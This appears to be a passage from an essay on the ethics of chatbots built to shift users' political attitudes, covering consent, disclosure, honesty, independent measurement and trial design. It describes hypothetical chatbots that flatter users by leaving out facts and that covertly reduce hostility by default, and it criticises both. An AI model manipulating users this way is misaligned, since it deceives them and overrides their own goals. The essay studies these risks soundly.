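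Facebook's experiment on emotional contagion, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published in 2014, contained no false claims. For a week in January 2012, in a study of 689,003 people, the company hid some cheerful posts from some users' feeds and some gloomy posts from others'. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts then used slightly fewer cheerful words themselves. The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent.

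The effects were tiny, and Piccardi and colleagues later changed people's feeds in a similar way without causing the same anger. Their participants had volunteered and installed a browser extension, while Facebook's users didn't know anyone was trying to affect their mood. An influence can therefore wrong people who had no chance to refuse it, even if it is small and involves no lies.

### Five conditions

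These cases suggest five conditions for an acceptable attitude target:

- The user chose the goal.
- The developer discloses the aim and the method, and the method still works once people know about it.
- Rules about honesty take priority over the target.
- People with different political views share the target.
- Someone independent measures the effect, and the user can leave.

**Choosing the goal.** Nearly everybody wants their beliefs to be true, and a person who reads evidence can reject it, so a chatbot doesn't need permission to tell a user who asks that NASA didn't stage the moon landing. The same reasoning applies to the conspiracy experiments, whose participants hadn't asked anyone to change their beliefs. But there is no comparable general wish to feel warmer towards Republicans, so a chatbot that aims to increase warmth needs the user's permission.

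**The publicity test.** Thaler and Sunstein argue in *Nudge* that governments shouldn't use methods they would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. A stricter version also requires that the method still work when people know about it. Debunking by AI passes this version, because people changed their minds even when they knew the AI was trying to persuade them.

But the disclosure has to cover the method as well as the general aim. The flattering reply about gun-safety bills would not work if it included the sentence "This answer leaves out the Republicans who voted against the bills, because you might like the party less if you knew." The agreeable partisan chatbots in Kim and colleagues' experiment might also have failed if participants had known that the researchers assigned the chatbot's party and opinion at random.

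The test isn't enough by itself. Facebook could have told users what it was doing, and seeing fewer cheerful posts might still have made them gloomier. The test can also exclude harmless methods, such as a joke that relaxes people only if they don't know it is meant to. A developer might reasonably disclose that the chatbot sometimes jokes to lighten the mood, without announcing each joke.

**Honesty has to take priority over the target.** The developer therefore has to accept sometimes missing the target. If the Democrat asks whether a Republican senator defended political violence, and he did, the chatbot has to tell her, even if she then rates Republicans more coldly.

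**A shared target.** One condition is that the people who bear a target's effects could reasonably accept it. Requiring everyone to share the target would be too strict. Someone who wants to stop enjoying meat can reasonably ask a chatbot for help, although most people don't share her goal. Other people's agreement matters more when the target affects them. If a man asks a chatbot to make him angrier at immigrants, he can't consent for the people who will have to deal with his anger.

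**Measurement and exit.** A company that advertises a depolarizing chatbot has an interest in reporting that it works, so someone else should check. Users also need to be able to quit and delete whatever the chatbot has stored about their weak points. But quitting protects them less than it does with most products, because they keep the attitudes the chatbot gave them.

### Consent to becoming someone who would consent

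A user's consent depends on her preferences, and an attitude target may change those preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues describe two relevant concepts in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a wish not to have racist instincts. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. For example, someone may be happy to lose her anger by learning something new but object to losing it through a trick.

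The Democrat who wants to stop hating her brother-in-law before Thanksgiving has a preference (she would like to avoid him) and a meta-preference (she wishes she didn't feel that way). Her consent is based on the meta-preference, which can stay the same while her feelings change. She should also have a say in the method. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. So a chatbot shouldn't remove anger she has thought about for years just because she has a vague wish to be more forgiving.

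The claim that the user would agree if she were calm and fully informed is a weak substitute for her actual consent. Franklin and colleagues point out that using rational reflection as the standard already relies on a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge when they are emotional. The claim is especially weak here because the dispute is about whether she ought to be calm, so a company that consults only the calm version of her has decided the question in advance.

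Asking her afterwards doesn't settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues explain why with the example of Bob, who is glad after a system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob instead starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that follows his initial preferences will keep feeding him conspiracy theories. DebunkBot would go against those preferences, and he might be glad of it later. Carroll and colleagues observe that two cases can have the same mathematical structure and still strike us very differently. DebunkBot differs from the system that misled Bob in that it gives him good evidence.

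Consent can also change over time. In another of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food. People reasonably disagree about what the assistant should do. For political attitudes, there is a good case for letting the user stop at any time, even if she earlier asked the chatbot not to let her. The news may have given her a new reason to be angry, and a chatbot that held her to last month's request would be trying to keep her attitude warm despite that reason.

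A developer could record at the start what the user wants and what limits she sets. For instance, she might want to get through dinner without a fight but not to change her vote. A month after the last conversation, the developer would show her this record and ask whether the chatbot had kept to it. If warmth fades as quickly as it did in Kim and colleagues' study, much of the chatbot's influence would be gone by the time she answered.

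### Measuring attitudes without rewarding them

A developer who never rewards attitude change still needs to know whether it happens. The most reliable method is a randomized trial that compares the chatbot with an ordinary version. A common formula gives the number of people required:

> people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The two decimals give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees and an effect of 2 degrees, each group needs about 1,570 people. That is a large sample for a university laboratory but a small one for a company with millions of users.

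Some of the measures should stay hidden from the people who build the model. An outside group could ask users about warmth, as the developer does, and also measure things the developer never sees, such as how accurately users describe each party or whether they would accept losing an election. If warmth rises while accuracy falls, the chatbot is probably flattering someone. The hidden measures remain useful only as long as nobody adjusts the model to improve them.

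The developer should also write a stopping rule before the trial starts, because a rule written afterwards is too easy to adjust to excuse a disappointing result. For example, the developer might switch the feature off if users' accuracy about either party drops by more than 2 points, or if more than 5% of users say a month later that they regret taking part.

Frequent checking causes false alarms. If a developer tests a harmless chatbot every month with a 5% risk of error, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

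> 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%

A false alarm about harm may require only an afternoon of rereading transcripts, so a developer could tolerate several. But false positives also occur when looking for good news. If a company checks monthly and announces its best result, that result will often be due to chance.

Choosing which model to release can still turn monitoring into a target, and users' attitudes can then drift quickly. Suppose a company chooses from ten models each month by how warm their users feel. The models' true effects on warmth have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and so does the survey error. On average, the chosen model's true effect will be about 1.1 degrees above that of a typical candidate. If each month's candidates start from the last chosen model and vary as much as before, the gains add up to about 13 degrees in a year. Real models wouldn't keep varying this much, so the actual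 drift would probably be slower.

To prevent this, the company could choose its release before anyone opens the survey results. The monitoring team could halt a release under the stopping rule but not pick its replacement. Halting is still a mild form of selection, because if the team stops only models that make users colder, the remaining models will gradually make users warmer. An unexpected rise in warmth should therefore trigger the same review as a fall. Engineers should fix only the faults that reviewers can find in the models' answers.

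### Three chatbots

The table shows how the conditions apply to three chatbots: one that a user asks for help understanding her opponents, one that reduces hostility by default without telling anyone, and one that must reduce hostility because a government requires it.

| Condition | Requested helper | Undisclosed default | Government requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal | Yes | No | No |
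| Disclosed, and works once known | Yes, if it relies on accurate information | No | The aim is probably public, the method may not be |
| Honesty comes first | Depends on the design | Depends on the design, but users can't ask | Depends on the law |
| Those affected could accept the target | Usually | Disputed | Disputed, even after a vote |
| Independent measurement and exit | Possible | Outsiders don't know what to measure | Little exit if every chatbot must comply |

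The requested helper can meet all five conditions if the developer reads the request carefully. The user asked to *understand* Republicans, not to like them. She may understand much better why they oppose a rifle ban and still think they are wrong, or even like them less. If the developer counted that as a failure, it would be replacing her goal with its own. A rule requiring accurate, well-chosen answers would probably serve her better than a reward based on thermometer ratings.

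The undisclosed default is unacceptable however well it works. Suppose it makes millions of users 4 degrees warmer without a single false statement. Those users, like the people in Facebook's experiment, still had no chance to refuse. The company could improve on this by announcing the feature and letting users turn it off, but many people never change a default, so leaving it on is weak evidence that they agree. The company would do better to keep the feature off until a user asks for it, which would turn the chatbot into the requested helper.

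Even if the government requirement followed an open debate and a fair vote, it would fail the test of individual choice. Users couldn't escape it by changing chatbots, and officials would have an interest in both the attitude and the reported results. A government could avoid much of this by requiring companies to offer an optional tool for understanding political opponents, with honesty rules and outside evaluation. Citizens who wanted to stay angry could then ignore it.
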